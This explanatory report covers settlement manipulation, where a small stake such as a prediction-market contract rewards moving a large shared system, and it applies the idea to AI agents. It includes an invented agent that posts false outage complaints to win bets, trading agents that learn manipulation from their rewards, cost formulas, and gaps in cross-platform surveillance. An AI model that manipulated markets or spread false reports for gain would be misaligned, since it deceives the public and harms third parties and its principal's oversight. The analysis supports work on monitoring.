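# Overseeing AI agents that can profit from small stakes by moving large shared systems

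## What does it mean for a small stake to reward moving a large system?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions with little step-by-step human direction. It may answer mail, post messages, move money or place orders on behalf of a principal, the person or firm it works for. Some agents can also act on the thing that their own or their principal's money depends on. People in finance have known about the human version of this problem for decades. In cash-settlement manipulation, a trader takes a position in a contract and then trades in the underlying market to move the price that determines the contract's payout. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) traces the idea to a 1992 model by Kumar and Seppi. An AI agent with the right access could do the same in markets and in other systems.

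Suppose a marketing firm has an agent run 300 social media accounts for its clients. The agent has also spent $1,000 on 2,000 contracts, each of which pays $1 if an outage-tracking website shows more than 5,000 complaints about a certain bank's payment app at noon, and nothing otherwise. At 11:50 the count is 4,900. The agent posts 150 complaints from the accounts it manages, the count passes 5,000, and the contracts pay $2,000. Meanwhile, shops that watch the tracker stop taking the app over lunch, and customers who hear of an outage try to move their money elsewhere. The agent makes a profit of $1,000, while other people may lose many times that, and none of their losses appear in the agent's financial records.

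### The four parts

The incentive in this case has four parts. The *stake* is anything whose value to the agent or its principal depends on the state of another system, such as the 2,000 contracts here. The *target system* is that other system, which is larger and shared by many people, most of whom have no bet on it. Here it is the tracker and the payments that depend on it. The agent's *reach* is the set of systems it can affect through its tools, accounts, money or messages, and the 300 accounts give it reach over the tracker. The *settlement rule* turns a price, measurement or report into the stake's payoff, which here is one dollar per contract if the count exceeds 5,000 at noon. The *push* is the action on the target system that changes the payoff, in this case posting the 150 complaints.

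The agent has a reason to post false complaints only when all of these parts are present. Without the contracts, it gains nothing from a higher count. If the contracts paid on a random number instead, there would be no shared system to disturb. Without the accounts, or some other way to change the count, the agent could only wait for noon like any other bettor. If the contracts settled on the bank's own log of failed payments, the same 150 posts would still mislead the shops but would not change the payoff.

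The settlement rule is the least obvious of these, and Dai, Jia and Yu model it exactly. In their model, a contract pays one dollar if an asset's closing price ends above a threshold, the *strike*, and nothing if it ends below. Random noise can shift the reading of the price by up to ε in either direction. Let *m* be the market's final estimate of the asset's value, measured from the strike. The contract's expected payoff is 0 when *m* is below −ε, 1 when *m* is above ε, and ½ + *m*/(2ε) in between. If ε is 2 dollars, a trader who pushes *m* from −1 to +1 raises the expected payoff from 25 cents to 75. If ε is 200 dollars, the same push adds half a cent. As the noise grows without limit, the expected payoff stops depending on the market, and nobody has a reason to push.

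The formula also explains how something small can reward moving something large. The push does not have to move the system far. It has to carry one number across one line at one moment, and an all-or-nothing contract pays in full for the last inch. The Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied lasted five minutes each. In the median round about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands, against 3.15 million dollars of Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. A change of rule alone weakened the link. In August 2026 Polymarket, which lists the contracts, stopped settling them on a single reading and moved to an average over the final 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push shifts the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The signs of pushing then largely disappeared. (Whether a particular push earns more than it costs is a separate calculation.)

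### The instruments

Such stakes are often *derivatives*, contracts whose value comes from something else, such as an asset's price. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a wheat future, an agreement to deliver wheat at a given price on a certain date. Its value rises and falls with the price of wheat, even if the holder never owns any.

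A *prediction market* is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. If a one-dollar contract trades at 60 cents, traders commonly read that as a 60% chance of the event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, treats these contracts as derivatives. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded 25 billion dollars in 2025. Dai and colleagues note that by April 2026, the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket together handled about 24 billion dollars in a single month.

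A *benchmark* is a published figure, computed from trades or reports, that other contracts are tied to. For example, the price set in Nasdaq's closing auction applies to the trades in that auction and also settles a family of all-or-nothing options on the Nasdaq-100 index. Anyone who moves a benchmark changes the value of every contract tied to it.

An *oracle* is a service that gives an automated contract data from outside the blockchain it runs on. Polymarket's contracts cannot look up the price of Bitcoin themselves, so an oracle called Chainlink supplies it. Several firms each compute an average price across many exchanges, independent operators each take the median of those averages, and Chainlink's network publishes the median of the operators' results.

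### Price, measurement, report

What the settlement rule reads determines where a push has to land.

Some stakes pay out according to a market price. An agent can move that price by trading or by getting other people to trade. Trading to move the price costs money because the agent's own buying drives up the price it pays. Combining prices from many exchanges doesn't force a manipulator to trade on all of them, because traders who profit from gaps between exchanges keep the prices close together. Dai and colleagues found that the price on Binance was typically within about 2.5 basis points (0.025%) of the oracle's combined price. A large enough order on one exchange can therefore move the combined price past the strike, the level that determines the payout.

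Other stakes settle on a measurement, such as a temperature, a rainfall total or a count of complaints. US exchanges have listed contracts on temperature, precipitation and wind since the 1990s. An agent can move the reading by changing the thing measured or by interfering with the instrument. It doesn't have to trade through an order book to do either, so the cost of moving the reading may be unrelated to the size of the market that depends on it.

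A stake's payout can also depend on a reported event, such as whether a public figure attended a dinner or used a certain word in a speech. Someone holding the stake may try to cause the event or influence whoever reports it. In September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges about bets on what a named person will say, whom they will meet or where they will appear. Such bets are unusually open to manipulation, and an exchange has to address that risk before offering them, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. The person named in the bet decides the outcome and can usually open an account to bet on it.

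### What it is not

Insider trading is the closest comparison, but an insider knows the outcome, or has a good idea of it, without causing it. Most theory of prediction markets assumes that traders cannot influence the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) drops that assumption. Its example is a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also sway it. In the paper's model, two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private clue. Alice trades, Bob may trade after her, and then both cast a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. Once Alice has moved the price above one half, her best vote is 1, whatever Bob does. If Bob is likely enough to trade as well, Alice picks a price that lets the two of them split the profit, and that price reveals very little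 of what either of them knew. An insider's trades, by contrast, tend to make the price more accurate.

US enforcement follows a similar line, though one case fits awkwardly. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) contrasts Santos, a former congressman, with an Army soldier and a Google engineer whom the authorities accuse of betting on confidential information from their work. Santos bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Because the information about his plans was his own, he had not stolen it, so the CFTC charged him with manipulation. A member of his staff who traded on the same plans could have faced an insider-trading charge. Although Santos controlled whether he attended, he made his money from price moves that followed his posts. He posted about what suit to wear, the price of "Yes" rose, and he sold; he later bought "No",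 posted from an airport, and sold again. He gave up about $17,500 in profits and paid a penalty of the same size.

That makes Santos a borderline example of a different problem, distorting only the price of the bet. A rich trader can do this just by buying, without influencing the event. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among others who partly follow the market price, and examines when such a trader can hold the price away from what people believe. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that the distortion can last but that later traders partly undo it by betting against a price that looks too high. The damage mostly stays among the bettors. The distinction between distorting a price and moving a shared system weakens when outsiders act on the price, since a forecast that newspapers quote is itself a shared system.

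Ordinary hedging is harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a hedger can have all four parts. An airline that buys fuel futures has a stake in the price of fuel and, if it is a big enough customer, some influence over it. But the futures make the airline care less about the price, because any loss on them is offset by cheaper fuel. Pushing the price makes sense only for someone whose stake is larger than the exposure it offsets. From outside, hedging can still look like manipulation, since a dealer who has sold Bitcoin contracts may buy Bitcoin to cover the risk. Dai and colleagues distinguish the two in two ways. First, a dealer builds up cover gradually as the exposure grows, while a manipulator trades in a burst at the end. Second, when a contract is all but decided, its value hardly responds to small price moves, so the dealer has almost nothing left to cover and hedging doesn't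 explain a large late order.

The four parts describe an incentive, and having that incentive is not in itself wrongdoing. But Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z), which Akin Gump quotes, bars anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence".

### Where an agent's stake comes from

The simplest source of such a stake is the principal's portfolio. Suppose an agent schedules the machinery in a factory whose owner also holds electricity futures. If the agent is instructed to make the owner better off, the futures give it a stake in electricity prices, even though it never trades them and may have learned of them by chance from a bank statement.

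An agent may instead run the account that holds the position. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that AI agents already trade million-dollar assets. A trading agent can also do more than place orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) puts a trading agent in a simulated market and lets it write social media posts, so the same system holds the position and speaks to the people whose trades set the price.

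In a side bet, the agent's influence over a system comes before its stake. The agent can already affect the system through its ordinary work, notices that a contract depends on that system, and bets whatever funds it can spend. An inspection on the day of deployment would find no stake because the agent had not yet placed the bet.

The last source of a stake is a term in the training reward, the score that a developer uses to shape an agent's behaviour. If the score rises with trading profit or a published ranking, the reward formula is the settlement rule, and no exchange has a record of the stake. The agent doesn't need to want money. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) warns that a trading agent may learn to exploit its own effect on prices by "simply following a reward maximisation logic". An older simulation, *Does an artificial intelligence perform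 market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), produced a trader that learned to manipulate the market, although its builder had not intended this. It also notes that a trader trained only on historical prices, which its orders cannot move, might never discover the strategy. The learned behaviour remains after training ends, even though it may no longer make money for anyone.

### Who can see it

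In the outage tracker example, the prediction market has a record of a winning 1,000-dollar bet, one of thousands that day. The social network has 150 complaints about a bank, from accounts that have posted about many things, and the tracker has only a count. None of the three companies has grounds for alarm, because the bet was placed on one platform and the complaints were posted on another. US law does little to connect the two. Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains that an exchange must detect and investigate violations of its own market's rules. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* recommends that prediction platforms look for unusual trading that coincides with coordinated information campaigns, which they cannot do from their trading records alone.

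Financial regulators partly address this problem with *intermarket surveillance*, which combines trading records from several markets to find conduct that cannot be detected from one market's records alone. Cross-platform monitoring would extend this to AI agents by matching the stakes they hold on one online service with the actions they take on another.

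## When does the disturbance pay for itself?

Even when an agent has a stake, a system within reach and a settlement rule it can influence, moving the system may cost more than the stake returns. The same comparison applies to a gas trader, a bettor on Bitcoin and the marketing agent with its 300 accounts.

Let *N* be the size of the stake, counted in units such as barrels or contracts. Let Δ*v* be the amount by which the push raises the expected payoff of each unit. Let *C* be the cost of the push, *F* the penalty if someone catches the agent, and *p* the probability of that. The push pays when

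*N*Δ*v* > *C* + *pF*

Dividing the right-hand side by Δ*v* gives the *break-even stake*, (*C* + *pF*)/Δ*v*, the smallest stake at which the push pays for itself.

The inequality leaves out what the agent paid for the stake, because that money is gone whether or not the agent pushes. Dai and colleagues treat the purchase price the same way in their model. As an odd result, a holder who is about to lose has more reason to push than one who is about to win. Their manipulator buys if the price has fallen below the strike, but does nothing if earlier trading has already raised it above the strike, since her contract will pay anyway.

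*N* also measures exposure, which can be much larger than the money put down. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of Brent crude futures, where a deposit of about $3,500 bought exposure to 1,000 barrels worth about $70,000. The *N* in the inequality can therefore be twenty times the deposit.

### When the payoff follows the price

Suppose each unit of the stake gains a dollar for every dollar the price rises, as a futures contract does. Let *k* be the *price impact*, the amount the price rises for each unit the agent buys. Buying *q* units raises the price by *kq*, so a stake of *N* units gains *Nkq*.

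The agent pays a little more for each successive unit. The first costs almost nothing extra and the last costs *kq* extra, so the average is *kq*/2 and the total is *kq*²/2. If the price falls back to where it started before the agent sells, it loses that whole amount. Leaving fees and penalties aside, the profit is

*Nkq* − *kq*²/2

The gain grows in proportion to *q*, while the cost grows with *q*². Profit is highest when *q* = *N*, where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost, and the profit there is *kN*²/2.

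In an invented oil market, every 1,000 barrels bought raises the price by one cent, so *k* is 0.00001 dollars. Someone with futures on 10,000 barrels makes the most profit by buying 10,000 barrels, which raises the price by 10 cents. The futures gain $1,000 and the purchase loses $500, for a profit of $500. Someone with futures on 100 barrels, a stake a hundred times smaller, does best to raise the price by a tenth of a cent, for a profit of five cents, which is ten thousand times smaller.

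Fees then remove the small player's incentive. If buying and reselling a barrel costs *f* in fees, even the first barrel is worth buying only when *Nk* is greater than *f*. With a fee of one cent a barrel, nobody with a stake below 1,000 barrels has any reason to push the price.

So when the payoff is proportional to the price, a small stake justifies only a small push, and moving a large market takes a large position. Zhang's illustration is a trader with futures on 10 million units of natural gas, tied to a benchmark for gas delivered at the Houston Ship Channel. Gas trades at $3. She buys 2 million units of physical gas, the benchmark goes to $5, and the futures gain $20 million. If the price climbed evenly as she bought and she later resells at $3, she loses $2 million on the gas. (By the formula she should have bought 10 million units and driven the price to $13. Price impact is unlikely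 to stay that regular over so wide a range, and she would have nowhere to put the gas.)

### Trading alone

If *N* is zero, the profit is −*kq*²/2, a loss for a push of any size. Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a similar argument in a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article, which asked whether the law should prohibit manipulation at all. They thought that manipulation by real trades, without lies or sham transactions, was "self-deterring" because people who tried it would lose money and stop.

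Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, set out the argument that buying shares to push up their price and then selling them loses money. In a liquid market, someone who sells a share can replace it with a similar one, so a large purchase should hardly move the price. If the price rises anyway because the market thinks the buyer has private information, it will come back down when she sells, because the market will think the same about her sale. She also buys at the dealers' asking price and sells at their lower bid, and the gap can be wide. Verstein (2015), in *Benchmark Manipulation*, cites a moment when dealers would buy shares in Catamaran Corporation at $51.24 and sell them at $54.00, so a manipulator had to raise the price by about 5% just to break even. Fischel and Ross added that courts cannot tell a manipulative purchase from an ordinary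 one, so a ban would deter honest traders.

Fox and colleagues reject part of this. Dealers in an anonymous market have to treat any order as possibly informed, so purchases do move prices. The price may also rise more when a manipulator buys than it falls when she sells. For example, many traders who have bet on a fall leave standing orders to buy if the price rises past a certain level. If her purchases trigger those orders, the price rises further without her buying more, and her later sales may not trigger any similar orders. But such opportunities are hard to detect, and Fox and colleagues expect them to be fairly rare. So Fischel and Ross were mostly right about manipulation by trading alone.

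Fischel and Ross's argument depends on the manipulator having to make her money by reselling. If she has an outside stake, she can buy high, sell low and accept the loss in exchange for a larger gain elsewhere. Fox and colleagues call this manipulation with an "external interest", and think that any sizable interest will cover the trading costs. Verstein notes that Fischel and Ross themselves accepted that manipulation deters itself less when its purpose is to profit from a contract.

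The prosecution of the trader John Mulheren shows how far the gain from a higher share price can exceed the loss from buying the shares. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held 6,715,700 shares in Gulf & Western, and the company's chairman had offered to buy Boesky's block at the prevailing New York Stock Exchange price. Boesky told Mulheren that it would be great if the stock traded at $45. The next morning Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes Boesky and Icahn called the chairman to sell. The extra 25 cents a share brought them $1,678,925. The stock closed at $43.63, and Mulheren lost $64,406.

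The jury believed that Mulheren had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky. An appeals court acquitted him in 1991 (Yadlin, 2001, *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?*). If the jury was right, each dollar Mulheren lost earned the other two men about $26.

Fox and colleagues would penalise a purchase made just before the value of the buyer's outside interest is fixed, because few honest traders would happen to buy then. This works only if the regulator knows about the outside interest. In Mulheren's case, the orders were visible on the exchange, but the arrangement that made them worthwhile was a private conversation.

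Benchmarks make manipulation even cheaper. Verstein points out that Fischel and Ross had whole markets in mind, whereas a benchmark usually draws on a small part of one. The main currency benchmarks, for example, used trades from a two-minute window on a single venue, so a manipulator had to move only the prices of those trades. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) also finds that firms with small market shares can shift a published index a long way if they are willing to lose money on well-placed trades.

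### When many people try it

The classic theory of the problem comes from Kumar and Seppi (1990; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 1992). Older futures contracts ended in physical delivery, and the traditional fraud was the corner, in which a trader bought both the futures and the deliverable commodity, then charged the people who owed delivery as much as possible. A cash-settled contract ends in a payment, so nobody can corner it, but Kumar and Seppi showed that a trader can still expect to profit by moving the settlement price, even without special knowledge of the asset.

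They also found that as the number of manipulators grows, their profits fall to zero, but their effect on the market's liquidity does not disappear. This matters for AI agents because a developer can easily copy them. If a thousand copies of an agent discover the same trade, each may earn almost nothing while the market still absorbs all their orders. Low profits would then be poor evidence that the agents were having little effect on the market.

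Going back to physical delivery only partly solves the problem. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) showed that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a delivery-settled contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner but easier for large sellers to manipulate.

### Measuring how manipulable a market is

The contracts that depend on a benchmark are often much larger than the trading that sets it, between 3 and 50 times as large in Zhang's examples. The Houston gas benchmark was based on at most 1.4 million units of trading a week, while open futures positions exceeded 75 million units for many delivery months. Zhang's main result is that this imbalance need not be alarming, although it looks that way.

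In Zhang's model, traders who may also hold contracts bid in an auction for the underlying asset, and the auction price becomes the benchmark. Each trader has a demand slope κ, the number of extra units she will take if the price falls by a dollar. A pipeline company with storage tanks and cheap credit has a high κ, and a retail investor has a low one. Let *d* be the number of extra units that everyone else together will sell her if the price rises by a dollar. For each contract she holds, she is then willing to buy

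κ/(κ + *d*)

more units of the asset at any given price. Zhang calls this the *manipulation coefficient*. It is below one because the trader ends up with gas she doesn't want, and each further unit is worth less to her. The simple formula for a proportional payoff had no such cost, which is why it told the gas trader to buy so much.

When many traders compete, the coefficient is close to the trader's *capacity share*, which is her κ divided by the sum of everyone's. With ten identical traders it is about one tenth, so a trader holding 100 contracts bids for about ten extra units. With a hundred identical traders, she bids for about one. A contract market can therefore be much larger than the market that settles it, as long as no single trader has a large share of the capacity to absorb the asset.

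Using the CFTC's reports on large traders, Zhang estimated that the largest capacity share ranged from about a tenth to a third, depending on the market. When the share is a tenth, contracts can reach roughly ten times the underlying volume before manipulation distorts the benchmark much, but when it is a third, manipulation may be a problem even if contracts are similar in size to the underlying volume.

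Zhang also proposes a *manipulation index* that a regulator could compute from total contract volume, total underlying volume and the largest capacity share. Under some assumptions, the square of the index is a rough upper limit on the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from manipulation. Zhang likens the index to the concentration index that antitrust authorities use to screen industries.

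Zhang's detailed studies of two benchmarks gave very different results. In the London gold auction, manipulation would add noise equal to only about 4 to 15% of the normal variance in gold's price from one auction to the next, even if the bidders held contracts worth five to ten times the gold traded there. The formula for the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, uses options that hardly anyone trades, and the model predicted that noise from manipulation would be about 22 times as large as the real changes in volatility.

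Zhang's 2021 version of *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* adds a test of whether the trades in an individual case would have made sense if the trader had held no contracts. A regulator that knew what an agent held could apply the same test to the agent's posts or sensor readings.

All of this relies on Zhang's simplifying assumption that a contract's payoff rises in a straight line with the benchmark. That assumption limits what the index can rule out, because a deep, competitive market can score well and still be worth manipulating for someone with an all-or-nothing contract.

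### When the payoff is all or nothing

With an all-or-nothing contract that pays a dollar, Δ*v* is the change in the probability of winning.

Suppose an agent holds 20,000 contracts that pay $1 each if Bitcoin closes above a certain price. It bought them for 50 cents each, or $10,000 in total. Shortly before the close, Bitcoin is just below that price and the chance of winning has fallen to 0.45. The agent buys $3 million of Bitcoin, which raises Bitcoin's price by 2.5 basis points (0.025%), and sells it after the close.

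The last dollar's worth of Bitcoin costs 0.025% extra and the average extra cost is half that, so the price impact costs $375. Fees add $600, for a total of $975. The chance of winning rises from 0.45 to 0.85, which is worth 0.40 × 20,000, or $8,000. Before any penalty, the expected profit from the push is $7,025.

The break-even stake is 975/0.40, or about 2,440 contracts, which cost $1,220 at 50 cents each. A bet of that size is enough to justify a $3 million purchase. If the payoff had been proportional to the price, the agent would have needed $3.9 million of exposure to Bitcoin to recover $975 from a 2.5-basis-point move.

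The result depends heavily on how close the price is to the line. In the table below, the push always costs $975, but its effect on the chance of winning shrinks as the price gets farther from the line.

| Rise in the chance of winning | Break-even stake with no penalty | Break-even stake with an expected penalty of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2,440 contracts | 14,940 contracts |
| 0.10 | 9,750 contracts | 59,750 contracts |
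| 0.01 | 97,500 contracts | 597,500 contracts |

An agent that pushed at random would mostly waste its money. One that waits for a close finish needs a far smaller stake, and waiting costs software very little. (Dai and colleagues found that the suspicious trading around Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts was heaviest in close rounds.)

In some ways, the example understates the agent's difficulties. The agent needs access to $3 million for a minute or so, and during that minute the price of Bitcoin may move for unrelated reasons. It also has to acquire the contracts. Zhang gives three reasons why traders don't build an enormous position just before settlement: sellers raise their prices as the buying goes on, counterparties eventually run out, and the buying pattern looks like evidence of intent.

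The example also assumes that nobody expects the push. Dai and colleagues drop that assumption in a model where the dealers know how often a manipulator takes part but can't tell which late order is hers.

In an illustrative example, an early sale has left the asset's price 0.30 below the strike, where the contract is certain to pay nothing. If dealers expected no manipulation, one late purchase costing 0.30 would bring the price back up to the strike and raise the contract's expected payoff from 0 to 0.50. Dealers who suspect manipulation raise the price by less. Once the purchase lifts the price only to 0.05 below the strike, the expected payoff and the cost are both 0.25, so the purchase no longer makes a profit.

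By their formulas, a manipulator who pushes at every such chance reaches that point if she takes part in about 8% of rounds, and she earns the most by taking part in about 4%. Other traders' suspicion therefore limits this kind of manipulation but doesn't end it.

### When the push needs no trading

The marketing agent that posted 150 false complaints bought nothing, so its push had no price impact and no fees. With *C* close to zero, the condition becomes

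*N*Δ*v* > *pF*

The expected penalty is then almost the only deterrent. Suppose the posts raised the agent's chance of winning from 0.30 to nearly 1, and the expected penalty was $7. The agent would break even with ten contracts, which would cost $5 at 50 cents each. If there were no chance of being caught, the posts would be profitable with a single contract.

The same thing has happened in finance with LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark based on banks' estimates of what they would have to pay to borrow. A bank could skew its estimate without making a trade. Zhang says the auction model may not suit such a market because false reporting is the main concern there. Contracts linked to LIBOR were worth more than $160 trillion in 2014, and banks have paid over $8 billion in fines for manipulating it and other interest rate benchmarks.

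Those fines deter less than their size suggests, because the inequality multiplies them by the probability of being caught. Verstein cites an estimate by Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš that more than 300 stock price manipulations go unaddressed for each one that authorities prosecute. If *p* is 1/300, the penalty has to be at least 300 times the profit to deter manipulation. For the Bitcoin push, which earned $7,025, that is more than $2.1 million. The ratio comes from stock exchanges, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents.

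A penalty also has to enter the agent's own calculation. A regulator can fine the principal, and a principal who expects that may restrain the agent. But an agent that maximises its account balance at the end of each day gives no weight to a fine that arrives two years later, so for that agent *pF* is zero, whatever the law provides. Conversely, an agent trained to refuse such actions outright will pass up profitable pushes. The inequality can therefore show whether a push would be profitable, but it can't predict whether a given agent will attempt it.

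### The damage to everyone else

The inequality leaves out harm to other people. The agent's gain depends on its own stake, and its cost depends on the trades or posts it makes, but the damage depends on how many others rely on the system, which can be any number. Suppose $500 million of other contracts settle on the same Bitcoin price at the same moment. A movement of 2.5 basis points shifts $125,000 between their holders, while the agent's profit is $7,025 whether or not those contracts exist.

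How bad this is depends on how people use the distorted figure. Fox and colleagues think that in the stock market the effects beyond the immediate parties are modest. While the distortion lasts, some traders lose by getting a worse price, but those on the other side of their trades gain the same amount, and dealers don't expect to lose. Fox and colleagues still favour legal sanctions.

Losses are larger in other models. In the illustration by Dai and colleagues, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that now pays out 47% of the time. In Zhang's gas example, buying fuel to move a benchmark can leave a shortage for people who need it, and it also makes the benchmark less useful to companies that hedge with it. In Zhang's 2021 model, even the traders who manipulate can end up worse off as a group, because each is exposed to the noise that the others create.

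Yadlin offers a partial defence of pushing prices. A trader who believes that a stock is mispriced may trade to correct it, which makes the price more accurate. Yadlin followed 45 stocks named in Israeli manipulation indictments, and the 22 most liquid later earned unusually high returns, which is what we would expect if some of the accused had been right about their value. The defence requires the trader to know something about the asset, so it doesn't apply to an agent that pushes Bitcoin up in one round and down in the next depending on which contracts it holds.

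Harm can still enter the sum indirectly. A court may base the penalty on the damage, which raises *F*. Or the principal may own some of what the push disrupts. If the marketing firm also ran a café that accepted the bank's payment app, the false outage would cost it some lunchtime sales.

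## Have traders moved a large market to win small bets?

Traders have probably moved Bitcoin's price on Binance to win small bets on Polymarket. Dai and colleagues studied Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts and found that, after these launched in February 2026, large orders began to arrive on Binance in the last ten seconds before settlement. The pattern largely disappeared in August, when Polymarket changed the settlement rule. But nobody has publicly matched a Binance order to a Polymarket bet, so the evidence is when the orders came and who made money.

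### The bet and the push

Each contract is a bet on whether Bitcoin's price will be at least as high at the end of a five-minute round as it was at the start. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. The strike is the opening price from Chainlink, the oracle. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared the strike with a single reading at the close. If that reading was at or above the strike, "Up" contracts paid a dollar and "Down" contracts paid nothing. Otherwise, the payouts were reversed.

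To push this contract, a trader first buys Up contracts during the round. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below the strike with ten seconds left. She sends a burst of buy orders to Binance, and the price there rises. Prices on other exchanges follow, and so does Chainlink's combined price. If the combined price reaches the strike by the close, her contracts pay. She can then sell the Bitcoin she bought.

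The move can be small, because in half of all rounds Bitcoin's price changed by less than 6.6 basis points from start to finish. But a buyer has to overshoot a little. Binance's price was usually slightly above Chainlink's, so a buyer who pushed Binance's price only just over the strike could still lose the bet.

In the rounds with the largest upward bursts, the suspected manipulators together held a net position of about 8,800 Up contracts by the close, which could pay at most $8,800. Net buying on Binance in the last ten seconds of those rounds averaged about $1.7 million, nearly 200 times as much.

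### What the model predicts

In the paper's model, one trader knows what an asset is worth, others trade at random, and a manipulator knows nothing about its value but may hold a contract on the asset. An order for the contract comes first, followed by two orders for the asset, the second just before settlement. The dealer in the asset sets prices without knowing who sent each order.

When a late purchase may be an attempt to push up the price, it is weaker evidence that the buyer knows something, so the dealer raises the price by less. This makes the asset cheaper to buy and its market more liquid by the usual measures, but the closing price becomes a poorer guide to what the asset is worth.

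Ordinary buyers of the contract also lose money. In the paper's illustration, its formulas imply that 7% of their loss becomes the manipulator's profit, 20% covers her cost of pushing the market, and 73% goes to the dealer who sells the contracts. The dealer loses money on sales to the manipulator but more than makes it back by charging everyone else 50 cents for a contract worth 47.

If the model is right, orders on Binance should be one-sided in the final seconds of a round, the price should move and soon reverse, and Binance's dealers should post more standing offers. These effects should be strongest when the bet is still close, and weaker for longer contracts. In the model, if informed traders place 30% of orders, the chance that the asset's price is exactly at the strike, where one more order decides the bet, is 15% after ten orders and 3.5% after thirty.

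### Before and after the launch

Dai and colleagues compared three periods:

- From 1 July to 8 October 2025, Polymarket had none of these contracts.
- From 9 October to 11 February 2026, it had fifteen-minute and four-hour versions.
- From 12 February to 8 April, it had the five-minute version too.

They cut every five minutes of Binance trading into thirty ten-second slices and compared the last slice with the first 25. Their main measure was net order flow, the gap between what active buyers bought and what active sellers sold.

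In the first period, the last slice looked like the others. After the five-minute launch, net order flow in the last slice, relative to the rest of the round, was 50% higher than before. Price moves in that slice were 15% larger, and standing offers near the current price were 5% larger. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas none had before the launch.

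Many other things could have changed in cryptocurrency markets between October and February, so it is more useful to compare rounds within the same eight weeks. Dai and colleagues called a round undecided if the Up contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, as it did in about 6% of rounds. In those rounds, the final jump in Binance order flow was 3.9 times as large as in the rest, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. Someone buying Bitcoin because of news would have no reason to favour the moments when a Polymarket bet was close.

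Dealers' behaviour also fits. In the last seconds of undecided rounds, standing offers near the price were about 19% larger on Binance, as the model predicts, and about 64% smaller on Polymarket. A Polymarket dealer has good reason to withdraw offers then, since anyone who buys Up contracts may be about to make Up win.

### Did the bursts decide the bets?

Dai and colleagues looked for rounds that might contain a push by dividing the net order flow in the last slice by the typical flow in the first 25. The median ratio was about 0.9. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds with ratios above 16, as manipulated. A disproportionate share of these rounds fell at night and on weekends, when the same order moves the price further.

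The table shows how often the underdog won, with and without a large burst in its favour. The favourite's chance is its price ten seconds before the close in the earlier period and 60 seconds before the close in the later period, after Polymarket changed the rule.

| Favourite's chance | February–April, burst for the underdog | February–April, other rounds | August–October, burst for the underdog | August–October, other rounds |
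|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Under the old rule, late bursts often changed who won. But a large purchase moves the price whatever the buyer's reason, so we can't infer from the table why people traded.

In rounds where one side already had at least a 90% chance of winning, 304 bursts backed the underdog and 300 backed the favourite. A manipulator gains almost nothing by helping a favourite that is nearly certain to win. We would expect this nearly even split if most of those bursts had nothing to do with Polymarket.

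Many of the rounds labelled as manipulated probably were not. In the months just before the rule change, 10.3% of rounds scored above 16, and in the months after it, 6.2% still did. If 6.2% is roughly the background rate, more than half of the labelled rounds may have contained only an ordinary large order.

### Who won and who lost

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of every wallet, or account. They classed 821 of the about 243,000 wallets that traded the contract as manipulators. To qualify, a wallet had to trade in at least five of the labelled rounds and make at least $2,000 from them overall.

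Those 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the labelled rounds, or about $5,100 a round, and roughly broke even in the others. In the labelled rounds, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and dealers lost $0.6 million, but dealers gained $3.1 million in the others. The model predicts that dealers lose to manipulators and gain from everyone else, but dealers normally earn money from the gap between their buying and selling prices anyway.

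Other accounts give different numbers. In July the cryptocurrency news site Unchained reported that retail traders bore 93% of the losses, while the November version of the paper gives 70.5%. These figures probably measure different things. Retail's $7.6 million is about 93% of net losses, which are what remains after subtracting each group's gains from its losses, while the 70.5% is a share of gross losses, before gains are subtracted. A news item from Singapore Management University, where one of the authors works, puts the whole transfer at about $1.28 million, which doesn't match the $8.2 million in the November version.

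The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance, so it isn't what manipulators took home. If buying and reselling $1.7 million of Bitcoin costs ten basis points in total, that alone takes $1,700 out of the $5,100. The total also depends on the paper's thresholds, ranging from $4.1 million to $10 million across the twenty combinations tested.

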